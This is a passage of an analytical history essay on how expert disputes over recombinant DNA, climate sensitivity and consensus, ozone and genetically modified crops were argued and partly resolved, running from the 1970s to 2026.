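The timing fits less well. Anderson presented his evidence on K-12 in February 1975, more than a year before the NIH issued its strict guidelines. Fredrickson attributes the delay to the pace at Asilomar, which he says left too little time to absorb such arguments. He directed the NIH from 1975 to 1981 and signed the guidelines, so he had an interest in this explanation. It is still plausible, because few people at Asilomar knew much about infectious disease. The polyoma results can't explain the first relaxation either, because Rowe and Martin published them the year after it.

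Fear of legislation was growing in the meantime. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, though none reached a full vote in either chamber. On 13 September 1977 Berg sent Daniel Nathans, another signatory of the 1974 letter, four drafts of a joint public statement. Berg (1977) had just heard that Senator Edward Kennedy was withdrawing his bill, and thought that if the whole matter died "our public statement would be unnecessary". The following February Nathans (1978) supported a similar statement because another bill was on the way. Nathans advised leaving out a reference to public anxiety, and asked whether anyone had really isolated the gene for the hormone somatostatin. (Researchers had in fact built an artificial version of it.)

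These letters are good evidence that Congress influenced when the scientists would speak. They don't show that it changed what the scientists believed, and Curtiss and Berg might well have reached the same view without it. But researchers who feared a new law had much more reason to publicise reassuring findings than to discuss the gaps.

Commercial interest pulled in the same direction. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and by 1978 its scientists had made human insulin in bacteria. Universities also had patents to consider. Writing about these, Fornell (1977) preferred oversight by the federal health department to Kennedy's proposed commission, because the department would treat "the proprietary aspects of our programs" properly. Fornell also hoped to "do our lobbying bit".

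In *Molecular Politics* (1994), Wright argues that the science remained too uncertain throughout to determine policy on its own. Britain offers a partial test. Trade unions representing laboratory workers had seats on its advisory body, and from 1976 to 1978 its policy differed from American policy, although scientists in both countries had the same data. The two countries' policies converged again after 1978, as both governments worried about falling behind foreign competitors. The British case shows that politics affected how strict the rules were, but it is weaker evidence that politics affected beliefs about the risk, because the new findings arrived in the same years.

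The absence of accidents was another influence, though at first it proved little. By about the start of 1978 scientists had completed more than 250 investigations with no known harm. If *n* independent trials produce no harm, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate of harm is about 3/*n*. For 250 investigations that is 1.2%, or one harmful project in 83. By 1983 laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones, which lowers the limit to a few in a million per clone. This limit covers only harm that somebody would have noticed by then, which excludes a cancer that takes 20 years to appear.

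Evidence and argument seem to have come close to resolving whether K-12 could start an epidemic. They don't explain as well why that answer mattered so much while questions about wild bacteria and other hosts remained open. Scientists in a small field with shared funding, growing commercial prospects and a common opponent in Congress were unlikely to press those questions for long. Over the following decades the technique became routine worldwide and caused no known epidemic, so the optimists were probably right about the danger, even on points they had not yet proved.

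### What the agenda left out

Around the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar in 2025, historians paid more attention to what the conference had not discussed. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* traces how public debate moved from the ethics of altering human beings, a central question in the early 1970s, to the risk of germs escaping from laboratories. Shortly before the conference, a citizen from Wisconsin wrote to Berg asking about the moral and political implications of genetic engineering, but the organisers had set up the meeting to answer a narrower question.

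The Asilomar conference also neglected biological weapons, and its containment rules could not stop people who meant to cause harm. Cobb (2025) argues in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against such weapons, would have raised the danger, but he was absent. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the treaty banning biological weapons came into force only a month after Asilomar. The Soviet Union, which had signed the treaty and sent five scientists to the conference, was by then secretly starting to apply genetic engineering to weapons.

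Scheffler challenges the idea that the dispute ended when experts agreed. In June 1982 a technician at Biogen, a biotechnology company in Cambridge, poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink, and the company's president ended up sampling sewer water. By 2024, some 90 communities around Boston had passed their own rules. Companies came to welcome these rules, because a town with clear rules was less likely to turn against a factory after the company had paid for it. The local controversy therefore ended through negotiation, which had to be repeated in each new town.

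*Scientific slop*, a paper on AI and genomics, calls Asilomar a rhetorical success and a substantive failure, partly because competitive pressure led to the removal of most restrictions within a decade. The removal alone is weak evidence of failure, since the organisers had said in 1975 that the rules should change as knowledge improved. A fairer complaint is that few ethicists or members of the public took part.

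About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 to mark the anniversary of the 1975 conference. The organisers invited many more people from outside molecular biology than the 1975 organisers had, and put weapons, artificial intelligence and the release of engineered organisms on the programme. Participants wrote separate appeals on particular subjects and signed the ones they agreed with, whereas the earlier meeting had voted on a single statement.

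## Climate change, 1979 to 2026

Molecular biologists could test their fears about engineered bacteria by feeding the bacteria to mice, but climate scientists have only one planet to study, and its climate takes decades to respond to emissions. Coal, oil and gas also already supplied most of the world's energy when the dispute began, so the precautionary camp had to persuade people to give up something they were using, which is harder than persuading them to wait for something new.

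Burning fossil fuels releases carbon dioxide, which lets sunlight in but absorbs some of the heat going back out to space. Physicists had known this since the nineteenth century, but they did not know how much warming would follow.

### Climate sensitivity

In July 1979 nine scientists met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, because the White House science office wanted to know how far it could trust climate forecasts. They estimated how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled, a quantity now called equilibrium climate sensitivity. *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (Charney, Arakawa and colleagues) put it "near 3°C with a probable error of ±1.5°C". The scientists searched for an overlooked effect that could reduce the warming to almost nothing and found none. They also thought the oceans might delay the warming by decades, and the foreword warned that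 a "wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late".

The estimate is the extra heat trapped by doubling carbon dioxide, divided by the extra heat the Earth sheds for each degree it warms. Doubling traps about 4 watts per square metre, and the Earth warms until it sheds that much more. If nothing else changed, it would shed about 3.2 watts per degree and warm by about 1.2°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which also traps heat, and melting snow exposes darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight. These feedbacks lower the heat shed per degree to somewhere near 1.2 watts, which gives about 3.3°C.

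Clouds are the main reason the answer stayed uncertain, because they both reflect sunlight and trap heat. The division also makes low values for warming easier to rule out than high ones. If the true figure is 1.6 watts per degree instead of 1.2, the warming is 0.8°C lower, but if it is 0.8 watts per degree, the warming is 1.7°C higher.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments set up in 1988 to review the research, has revisited the number in every major report.

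| Assessment | Range | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Charney, 1979 | 1.5–4.5°C | near 3°C |
| IPCC, 1990 and 1995 | 1.5–4.5°C | 2.5°C |
| IPCC, 2001 | 1.5–4.5°C | none |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2–4.5°C | 3°C |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5–4.5°C | none |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5–4°C | 3°C |

The table understates the progress made in the first 34 years. In statistics, a range given as a "probable error" has a 50% chance of containing the true value, whereas the IPCC's "likely" means at least a two-in-three chance. If Charney's group used the term in its textbook sense, its two-in-three range in 1979 would have been about 0.9°C to 5.1°C.

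The setback of 2013 came from better data. By then researchers could estimate sensitivity from observed warming, and they got about 2°C, while climate models and studies of individual feedbacks gave higher values. Carbon Brief's *Why low-end 'climate sensitivity' can now be ruled out* (2020), an article by some of the scientists involved, describes this mismatch as worrying and says that researchers then set out to explain it.

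Part of the explanation was that warming so far has been geographically uneven. In the IPCC chapter *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021) expect clouds to amplify warming more strongly as that pattern changes, so the historical record alone gives too low an estimate of climate sensitivity. Satellite observations and detailed simulations also helped halve the uncertainty about clouds by showing that low clouds over the subtropical oceans amplify warming.

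The other advance was to combine separate kinds of evidence. Steven Sherwood and colleagues, in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (2020), did this with Bayes' rule, using studies of feedbacks, the historical record and evidence from the distant past. A sensitivity value remained plausible only if it was reasonably compatible with all three. Values below 2°C fitted badly with each of them, and the last ice age was not as cold as values above 4.5°C would imply. They estimated a two-in-three chance that sensitivity was between 2.6 and 3.9°C.

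*Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity* (Zhou, Dou and colleagues, 2026) used satellite measurements of ice in clouds to correct climate models, which contain too little of it. As the air warms, clouds with more ice can turn more of it into liquid, and so reflect more sunlight. The correction moved the likely range for climate sensitivity to 2.5–3.7°C and the median to 3.0°C, but it relies on a relationship among only eight models.

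The Conversation's *40 years ago scientists predicted climate change and hey they were right* compares Charney's estimate with the warming that followed. Over 40 years, carbon dioxide rose by 21% and the world warmed by about 0.66°C, which corresponds to roughly 2.5°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide. The match is partly luck, since other greenhouse gases added to the warming, soot and sulphate pollution offset some of it, and the oceans were still warming in response. Even so, a forecast of negligible warming would have been badly wrong.

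A narrower range in an official assessment does not by itself show that individual scientists came to agree. In 1995 Granger Morgan and David Keith published interviews with 16 leading American climate scientists. At that time a large group disagreed with a very small one. Most gave a central estimate of 2°C to 4°C of warming, but one gave 0.3°C with hardly any uncertainty.

### Counting the papers

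Several researchers have tried to measure the size of the dissenting group by reading the abstracts of scientific papers. Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, published the first well-known count in *Science* in 2004. She examined 928 papers from 1993 to 2003 that listed "global climate change" as a keyword. Three-quarters accepted, openly or by implication, that humans were causing most of the recent warming. The rest took no position, and none disagreed. The anthropologist Benny Peiser replied that 34 of the abstracts rejected or doubted the consensus, but he later conceded that he was wrong about all but one. A better objection is that Oreskes counted papers on the effects of warming as accepting its cause, although a study of wheat in a hotter climate does not test why the climate is hotter.

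In 2013, John Cook and colleagues did a larger count with volunteers from Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate sceptics. They rated 11,944 abstracts, of which about 66% took no position on human-caused warming, 33% endorsed it, and 0.7% rejected it. Among the abstracts that took a position, 97% endorsed it. The team also asked authors to rate their own papers and got the same figure, although only about one in seven replied.

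This 97% became the most quoted figure in the dispute, and critics challenged it in two ways. David Legates and colleagues counted only abstracts that explicitly said humans had caused most of the warming, and found 41, or 0.3% of the total. Researchers seldom restate what their readers take for granted, so by that test hardly any biology paper endorses evolution. Richard Tol, an economist who accepts that the consensus is real, argued that correcting the raters' mistakes would lower the figure to 91%. Cook's team replied that Tol's correction implied the existence of about 300 papers rejecting human-caused warming, which nobody could find.

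In 2021 Mark Lynas and colleagues sampled 3,000 of the 88,125 climate papers published since 2012 and found four sceptical ones. Their headline figure of more than 99% counts papers that took no position as part of the consensus. Cook excluded such papers, and doing the same here gives 845 of 849, or 99.5%, so the share rose on a comparable measure.

A count of papers may not reflect the share of scientists who agree, and sceptics complain that journals reject their work. But surveys of climate scientists find similar agreement, and a very large number of dissenters would have to be missing from the literature to change the result. The more important limit is that these studies measured agreement about the cause of warming, so a scientist could be among the 97% and still expect the damage to be mild.

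### Two disputes that evidence settled

In 1990 Roy Spencer and John Christy, of the University of Alabama in Huntsville, published a temperature record from weather satellites, which measure the microwaves that oxygen gives off. For most of the 1990s it showed the lower atmosphere cooling slightly, or at least not warming, while thermometers at the surface showed steady warming. This was the sceptics' best scientific argument, because satellites cover almost the whole globe and are not affected by local heat sources, such as car parks, that can warm a surface thermometer.

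The satellite measurements also had errors. In 1998 Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel, of the Californian company Remote Sensing Systems, showed that the satellites were slowly losing height, which changed their viewing angle and added false cooling to the record. Their orbits also drifted, so a satellite that once passed over a place in the early afternoon would pass later each year, when the day had begun to cool. Spencer and Christy had corrected for this drift, but in 2005 Carl Mears and Wentz showed that the correction had the wrong sign in the tropics. Spencer and Christy agreed, and the warming trend in their data rose from about 0.09°C to 0.12°C a decade.

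A US government review that Christy helped write concluded in 2006 that there was no longer a serious global mismatch between satellite and thermometer records, though a mismatch remained in the tropics. The Alabama record now shows about 0.16°C of warming a decade. This dispute was resolved in the strict sense, because the two sides agreed on what counted as an error and the losing side admitted it. Spencer and Christy still did not join the other camp, and went on arguing that models exaggerate warming and that its dangers are small.

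Critics also questioned the thermometer records. Richard Muller, a physicist at Berkeley, suspected that growing cities, badly placed instruments and selective use of data had inflated the warming trend. In 2010 he started Berkeley Earth to redo the analysis. A foundation run by the industrialist Charles Koch, who funded groups opposed to climate policy, contributed $150,000. The team used some 36,000 weather stations, about five times as many as earlier groups. Where a record jumped because someone had moved a station, they split it in two and treated the parts as separate stations, which avoided the manual adjustments that sceptics distrusted. They also checked whether very rural stations showed less warming than the rest.

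Muller's project found that the land had warmed by about 0.9°C since the 1950s, close to what the existing groups had found. In 2012 Muller announced that he now thought humans were almost entirely responsible for the warming. Judith Curry, a climatologist who had worked on the project, found his argument about causes far too simple. She had a point, because it relied heavily on how well the temperature curve matched carbon dioxide and volcanic eruptions. Other scientists had made the case more thoroughly years before.

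Muller's critics in the sceptical movement were harder to persuade. Anthony Watts, who runs the blog Watts Up With That?, had promised before publication to accept whatever the project found, but then rejected its findings. He objected to the period analysed and to the release of results before peer review. Unlike Muller, he had not designed the test, and his reputation did not depend on it.

### Putting money on it

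A bet forces both sides to say exactly what would prove them wrong. In 2005 the British climate modeller James Annan bet two Russian solar physicists, Galina Mashnich and Vladimir Bashkirtsev, $10,000 that 2012–2017 would be warmer than 1998–2003. They expected a weakening sun to cool the planet. Annan won easily, and by his account they didn't pay. In 2011 Chris Hope, who models climate policy at Cambridge, bet two sceptics £1,000 each that 2015 would be hotter than 2008, and won.

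The bets that fell through are just as informative. Annan reported that Richard Lindzen, a prominent sceptic at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, would bet on cooling only at odds of 50 to 1. At those odds, betting on cooling is worthwhile if its chance is above about 2%, so Lindzen could have demanded them while being nearly certain of warming. Mainstream scientists have also challenged each other to bets. In 2008 a German group forecast that natural variation would pause warming for some years, and the scientists behind the blog RealClimate offered to bet against it. The group declined, and its forecast turned out to be wrong.

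These bets are not a fair sample, since people who bet are unusual and winners talk about their bets more often than losers do. The bets also tested only whether warming would continue.

### How the American parties moved apart

American voters divided by party while the experts were narrowing their differences. In Gallup's 1997 survey, about half of Republicans and half of Democrats said the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats and four in ten Republicans said so. Pew asked instead whether climate change is a major threat to the country. Between 2013 and 2022, the share saying yes rose from 58% to 78% among Democrats and stayed at a little under a quarter among Republicans.

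The timing of the partisan split suggests that politicians contributed to it more than science did. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, signed the United Nations climate convention in 1992. The split began around the time of the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which would have committed the United States to cut emissions. Jon Krosnick and colleagues interviewed Americans before and after President Clinton's campaign for the treaty that autumn. Average opinion barely changed, but strong Democrats moved towards the administration's view and strong Republicans moved away from it.

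Matthew Nisbet, a professor of communication, makes a similar argument in an essay for the Climate Shift Project. When trusted leaders disagree, their best-informed followers divide most, as they did over stem cells. The proposed remedies widened the division. The campaigner Bill McKibben called for an end to consumerism and economic growth, and Al Gore for a price on carbon, so people who valued commerce had reason to dislike the diagnosis as well as the remedies. This fits the cultural cognition research but does not explain why the gap opened when it did, since Republicans had valued commerce before 1997.

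In Britain the parties agreed for longer. Only a handful of members of parliament opposed the Climate Change Act of 2008, but in October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it. The science had become firmer in the meantime, so the change must have come from costs, party competition or both.

### Funded doubt

Some of the disagreement was manufactured. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Oreskes and the historian Erik Conway followed a few senior American physicists, among them Frederick Seitz and Fred Singer, through disputes over tobacco smoke, acid rain, ozone and climate. In each dispute, the physicists stressed what scientists did not yet know and argued that regulation should wait. Oreskes and Conway concluded that these men acted mainly from conviction, seeing environmental regulation as a step towards socialism, and that industries that stood to lose from regulation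 gave them money and platforms. In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute drafted a plan that defined victory as average citizens recognising uncertainties in climate science.

One of the book's subjects, William Nierenberg, chaired a 1983 National Academy of Sciences study that Oreskes and Conway accuse of playing down climate change. Nierenberg's son and two co-authors searched the archives and replied that the committee's members had accepted the study's summary as a fair account of their views.

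The clearest evidence that some of the doubt was insincere comes from the oil company Exxon. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) collected the global warming projections that Exxon's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 and compared them with later temperatures. Depending on the method, 63% to 83% were accurate. On average, they predicted 0.20°C of warming per decade, which is about how much occurred. In an earlier study, Supran and Oreskes found that about four-fifths of the company's research papers and internal documents that took a position acknowledged human-caused warming, while about four-fifths of its paid newspaper columns on the question expressed doubt. ExxonMobil accuses the researchers of cherry-picking. Some of the projections came from outside models, so although they show what the company knew, they don't show that it knew more than university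 scientists did.

The number of people the campaign persuaded is much harder to estimate. Robert Brulle counted 91 American organisations opposed to climate action, with a combined income of about $900 million a year, but most of them also worked on other subjects. The money probably had its greatest effect by giving Republican politicians arguments and experts when they wanted them, and voters then followed the politicians.

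### Telling people about the consensus

If doubt about the experts caused the divide, correcting that doubt should narrow it. Most people guess that far fewer than 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Sander van der Linden and colleagues reported in 2015 that telling Americans the true figure raised their estimate of it, which in turn slightly raised their belief in climate change, their worry and their support for action. Dan Kahan doubted that this would work outside a survey, because in everyday life people hear such messages from sources whose politics they know. He also pointed out that campaigners had been repeating the figure for years while the parties remained divided.

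In 2024, Bojana Većkalov and colleagues ran the largest test of telling people about the scientific consensus, with 10,527 people in 27 countries. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. A second group also read that 88% agree it is a crisis, and a control group read about something else. The 97% message raised people's estimates of the consensus enough to move someone from the middle of the control group to about the 68th percentile. It raised belief in climate change much less, to about the 54th percentile at best, and did not measurably change support for public action. Adding the statement about a crisis made no further difference.

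The message about scientific consensus did not backfire. It worked somewhat better on people on the right and people who distrusted climate scientists, largely because they had underestimated the consensus more. This counts against the view that such audiences automatically reject unwelcome expertise. But the volunteers read a single message online with nobody arguing against it, and most of the change was in what they thought scientists believed rather than in their own views.

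### What the damage would be

Charney's group declined to predict how society would respond to warming because its members did not consider themselves competent to do so. Those who did try disagreed far more than the physicists disagreed about temperature. A 1983 National Academy study came out as separately signed chapters because the committee could not agree on a joint assessment. According to bleu255's *1983 Changing Climate*, the economists' chapters differed from the physical scientists' in tone and conclusions.

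One of those economists, William Nordhaus, measured the gap in a survey published in 1994. He asked 19 experts, about half of them economists, how 3°C of warming by 2090 would affect the world economy. The median answer was a loss of 1.9% of income and the average was 3.6%, but answers ranged from nothing to 21%. The natural scientists' estimates were 20 to 30 times higher than those of mainstream economists. One economist thought the effect would be so small that it would take "a very sharp pencil" to see it.

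Only a few natural scientists took part, so the ratio is not precise. Both groups accepted the same 3°C of warming, but they may have been answering different questions. Economists saw that farming is a small part of a rich economy and that people adapt, while ecologists were looking at systems that nobody knows how to replace and may have counted losses that national income leaves out.

In a 2021 survey of 738 economists who had published on climate, 74% said that immediate and drastic action was necessary, compared with about half in 2015. Their median estimate was that 3°C of warming would reduce world output by about 5%. Estimates of the damage have not converged, though. The 2023 version of Nordhaus's model put the loss at 3°C at about 3%, while Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig estimated in 2024 that one degree of warming lowers world output by 12%. Another 2024 study, in *Nature*, projected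 a 62% loss by 2100. Other economists found that faulty data from Uzbekistan accounted for much of that figure, and the paper was retracted in December 2025.

Part of the disagreement is about values. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government discounted the future at about 1.4% a year, which makes a dollar of damage a century from now worth 25 cents today. At 4%, closer to the market returns Nordhaus preferred to use, it is worth 2 cents. Stern thought it wrong to give people less weight because they are born later, while Nordhaus thought a discount rate should reflect how people actually save and invest.

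The worst outcomes are even harder to estimate. The IPCC's 2021 report could not exclude a climate sensitivity above 5°C. Suppose warming of 3°C costs 2% of world income and warming of 6°C costs half of it. A 4% chance of the larger warming then adds 2% of world income to the expected loss, as much as the central estimate. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that if damage rises faster than probability falls, these unlikely cases dominate the calculation. Nordhaus replied that this holds only under special assumptions about how likely such extremes are and how much people would pay to avoid them.

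Luke Kemp and colleagues (2022) complained that scientists had neglected outcomes as bad as the collapse of societies or human extinction. Matthew Burgess and colleagues answered that the literature already relied heavily on scenarios with implausibly high emissions. Both sides accept the science of warming but disagree about how societies fail, for which there is no equivalent of the satellite record.

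### Why ozone was different

The same countries dealt with another global danger in 13 years. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Industry called this speculation, but the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was collapsing every spring, and in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required countries to halve production by the end of the century. They later tightened it to require a phase-out.

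Governments acted on ozone with evidence that was arguably no better than what they had on climate by the early 1990s, so stronger evidence is unlikely to explain why they acted. The National Academy's forecast of eventual ozone loss had fallen from about 16% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% in 1984. Nobody had predicted the Antarctic hole, and scientists did not announce the measurements that tied it firmly to chlorine until two weeks after governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

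Ozone depletion also had organised doubters. Singer attacked the science, and in 1995 Republicans in Congress introduced bills to undo the phase-out. The bills failed because manufacturers had already invested in substitutes.

Cost explains more of the difference between the ozone and climate disputes. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, endorsed international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell the replacements. The US government estimated that the Montreal Protocol's benefits to Americans would be more than a hundred times its costs. Fossil fuels had no comparable substitute in the 1990s, and the economies of whole regions depended on them.

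A 2022 Senate vote comes close to a controlled test. Some of the replacements for CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments amended the Montreal Protocol to cut them. They did so to limit climate change, which Republicans and Democrats had been fighting over for two decades. American manufacturers had alternatives ready and lobbied for the amendment. The Senate approved it by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour.

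### The American reversals of 2025 and 2026

Falling prices for solar panels and batteries did not end the climate dispute in the United States in the same way. President Trump began withdrawing the country from the Paris climate agreement on his first day back in office in January 2025. Congress cut tax credits for clean energy that summer, and in January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from the United Nations climate convention and the IPCC.

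The administration also sought scientific support, and in July 2025 the Department of Energy published a review of how greenhouse gases affect the American climate. Its five authors were Christy, Spencer, Curry, the physicist Steven Koonin and the economist Ross McKitrick. They accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet but favoured lower estimates of sensitivity, including one with a likely range of roughly 1.8–2.7°C. They also argued that warming would probably do less economic harm than commonly believed and that aggressive policies could do more harm than good. Their position was much closer to the IPCC's than sceptics' claims in the 1990s that satellites showed no warming, even though Christy and Spencer had produced the satellite record behind those claims.

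More than 85 scientists replied in September with a review of over 400 pages, accusing the five of selective citation and of repeating arguments that others had already answered. The same month, the National Academies concluded that the evidence of harm was beyond scientific dispute and had grown stronger since 2009. There is no sign that the exchange changed anyone's mind. The five had about two months to write their report, and the department had chosen all of them from one side. Unlike the satellite researchers, the two groups never agreed on what would count as an error.

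The argument mattered because of a legal document called the endangerment finding. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles if it finds that the gases endanger public health or welfare. The EPA made that finding in 2009. On 12 February 2026 it rescinded the finding and repealed every vehicle standard that depended on it (Johansson 2026, *GHG Standards Repeal*). On 17 September it repealed most of the 2024 limits on carbon from power plants.

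By then the agency had dropped the scientific argument. It mainly argued that the Clean Air Act gives it no power to regulate vehicle emissions for the sake of the global climate, and added that regulating them would be futile. In *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, Menton (2026) quotes and attacks a court motion by states, cities and environmental groups. According to the motion, the EPA had based its futility argument on a draft of the Energy Department review and then replaced it with a new analysis. The motion adds that the government had disbanded the five-person group and that a federal court found it had violated transparency laws. The sponsors of the largest reversal in American climate policy therefore did not have to win, or even finish, the argument about science.

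Some carmakers opposed reinstating the Biden climate standards, objecting to the cost and the timetable. Guillén (2026), in *Automakers urge court not to reinstate Biden climate standards*, reports their warning that they would need "drastic actions" to comply, including limits on sales of petrol vehicles.

Health and environmental groups, states and a group of young activists have challenged the repeals in the federal appeals court in Washington. The court has moved slowly. In April it set deadlines only for preliminary motions, according to *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton, 2026). Menton, who supports the repeal, suspects the court is leaving time for a Democratic president to reverse it in 2029, but the delay may have a more ordinary cause. As of early December 2026, the court had not issued a final decision in either the vehicle case or the power plant case.

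## Genetically modified crops, 1994 to 2026

Most experts disagreed with much of the public about genetically modified crops, and party loyalty had little to do with the dispute. This differed from climate change, on which most experts agreed but Americans split by party.

Breeders had long crossed plants or exposed seeds to radiation to cause random mutations, then kept the best offspring. Genetic modification adds a chosen gene, often from another species, using the recombinant DNA methods that had led biologists to halt some of their own experiments in 1974. Two traits account for nearly all the modified crops that farmers grow. Some plants survive a weedkiller, usually glyphosate, so the farmer can spray the whole field. Others carry a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) and make a protein that kills certain insects.

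### The European backlash

In May 1994 the Californian company Calgene began selling a tomato genetically modified to soften slowly, the first modified whole food in American shops. British shoppers did not object to modified food at first. From February 1996 two supermarket chains sold a purée made from modified tomatoes. They labelled it clearly and charged less for it, and customers bought about 1.8 million tins.

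In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with mad cow disease. Ministers had spent years insisting that beef was safe, so their assurances about other foods lost much of their credibility. That autumn the first American shipments of herbicide-tolerant soya reached Europe mixed with ordinary soya, and shoppers could not tell which products contained the modified soya.

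In August 1998 Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, said on television that modified potatoes had stunted rats' growth and weakened their immune systems. The potatoes carried a snowdrop gene for a lectin, a protein that protects against insects. Pusztai had fed other rats ordinary potatoes, with and without added lectin. Only the modified potatoes seemed to do harm, so he blamed the process of modification. The comparison was sensible, but the modified potatoes also differed from the ordinary ones in starch and protein, and each group had only six rats.

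The institute suspended Pusztai and did not renew his contract. In 1999 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, judged the work too flawed to support any conclusion, though *The Lancet* published part of it that October. No company was selling the potatoes. Many people nevertheless believed he had been punished for speaking out, and that belief probably damaged trust more than the rat results did. Sales of the purée collapsed, and supermarkets began removing modified ingredients from their own brands.

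In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, said they would block new approvals until the European Union (EU) had rules for labelling and tracing modified products. The EU approved no new modified crop between October 1998 and May 2004, though it never declared a moratorium. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, whose panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had operated a de facto moratorium, causing "undue delay", and that nine bans by individual countries lacked a proper risk assessment. The panel expressly declined to decide whether modified food was safe.

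The ruling had little effect on what European farmers planted. The EU had already resumed approvals, with compulsory labels, and since 2015 it has let member countries ban cultivation without giving a safety reason. More than half of them did. In GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*, opponents attribute the near-absence of modified crops in Europe to consumers and the market. That is plausible, since supermarkets can still refuse to stock modified food after a trade panel orders a government to process applications for it.

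### What the safety studies tested

In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed more than 900 publications. It found no substantiated evidence that food from the modified crops then on sale was riskier to eat than food from conventional ones. The committee examined the crops' chemistry and animal feeding trials, and compared disease rates in North America, where people had eaten modified food since the 1990s, with rates in Western Europe, where they mostly had not. It found no difference in rates of cancer, obesity, kidney disease or autism that modified food would explain.

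Most of this evidence concerned maize, soya and cotton with the two common traits, and the committee warned against sweeping statements about all modified crops. Many of the animal trials were small. The comparison between continents could also miss a small effect. If modified food raised the cancer rate by 1%, Americans would have about 17,000 extra cases a year, but differences in smoking and screening would hide them. The review is therefore much stronger evidence against a health catastrophe than against a small harm.

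The committee also disappointed the industry by finding no sign that modified crops had made American yields grow faster. Sheldon Krimsky, who had served on the Cambridge review board in the 1970s, reported with a colleague in 2017 that six of the committee's 20 members had undisclosed financial ties to the industry. Those ties should have been disclosed, but they are unlikely to explain the conclusion on safety, because European reviews, funded by governments that had little enthusiasm for the crops, had reached much the same conclusion.

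The best-known study on the other side appeared in September 2012. Gilles-Éric Séralini, a biologist at the University of Caen in France, followed 200 rats for two years. Some ate maize modified to tolerate the weedkiller Roundup, some ate the same maize sprayed with Roundup, and some drank water containing Roundup, each at three doses. Each sex had nine treated groups and one control group, with ten rats in each group. Séralini's team reported more tumours and earlier deaths in the treated rats. Two of the ten control females died early, compared with up to seven of ten females in the groups fed modified maize.

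Such small groups differ a lot by chance. If 40% of females died early regardless of diet, at least one of the nine treated groups would lose seven or more rats about 40% of the time, and a control group would lose two or fewer about one time in six. This strain of rat also often develops tumours in old age, and higher doses did not consistently do more harm. Journalists could see the paper early only if they agreed not to show it to other scientists, so many of the first reports carried photographs of tumours and no criticism.

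The journal retracted the paper in November 2013. Its editor had found no fraud but called the results inconclusive, which is an unusual reason for a retraction. Another journal republished the paper in 2014 without a new scientific review. Documents from later lawsuits showed that the editor had signed a consulting contract with Monsanto, the maker of the maize and the weedkiller, shortly before the paper first appeared. Critics had good reason to complain about the retraction, but the small size of the groups was still a weakness of the study. The EU then funded a two-year test of the same maize with 50 rats of each sex per group, and in 2019 the researchers reported no harmful effects.

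### Objections that do not depend on poisoned rats

Herbicide-tolerant crops changed farming in ways critics had predicted. Edward Perry and colleagues (2016) compared thousands of American farms from 1998 to 2011. Growers of tolerant soya used 28% more herbicide by weight than other soya growers, and the difference widened as weeds evolved resistance to glyphosate. When herbicides were weighted by environmental impact, the two groups used about the same amount. Growers of insect-resistant (Bt) maize used 11% less insecticide than other maize growers, so the findings can support both critics of weedkillers and supporters of Bt maize.

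Patents let companies forbid farmers to save and replant modified seed, and a few large companies now dominate the seed trade. Companies also used seed licences to control research. In 2009, 26 American specialists in maize insects complained to the Environmental Protection Agency that these licences prevented independent work on the crops. Most withheld their names because they relied on the companies' cooperation. Johan Diels and colleagues (2011) found that studies with an author employed by the industry were much more likely to favour modified products. Bias could explain this, but companies could also have been testing products they already had reason to think safe.

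| Complaint | Factual disagreement | Value disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Weedkillers | Do the crops increase total harm from spraying? | How much harm to wild plants is cheaper food worth? |
| Seed ownership | Do patents raise prices or reduce variety? | Should anyone own a plant's genes? |
| Consent | Do buyers treat a label as a warning? | Do people have a right to a label when no hazard is known? |
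| Research funding | Does industry money distort results? | How independent must the evidence be before a sale? |

The sociologist Dorothy Nelkin, whose work the Climate Shift Project essay summarises, saw the technology disputes of the 1970s mainly as arguments over who decides. That description fits the right-hand column well, and it also fits a 2016 survey by Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin. In the survey, 64% of Americans opposed modified food, and about seven in ten of those opponents wanted it banned however great the benefits and small the risks. A new feeding trial would not address that position, though people may state it to a pollster more readily than they would act on it.

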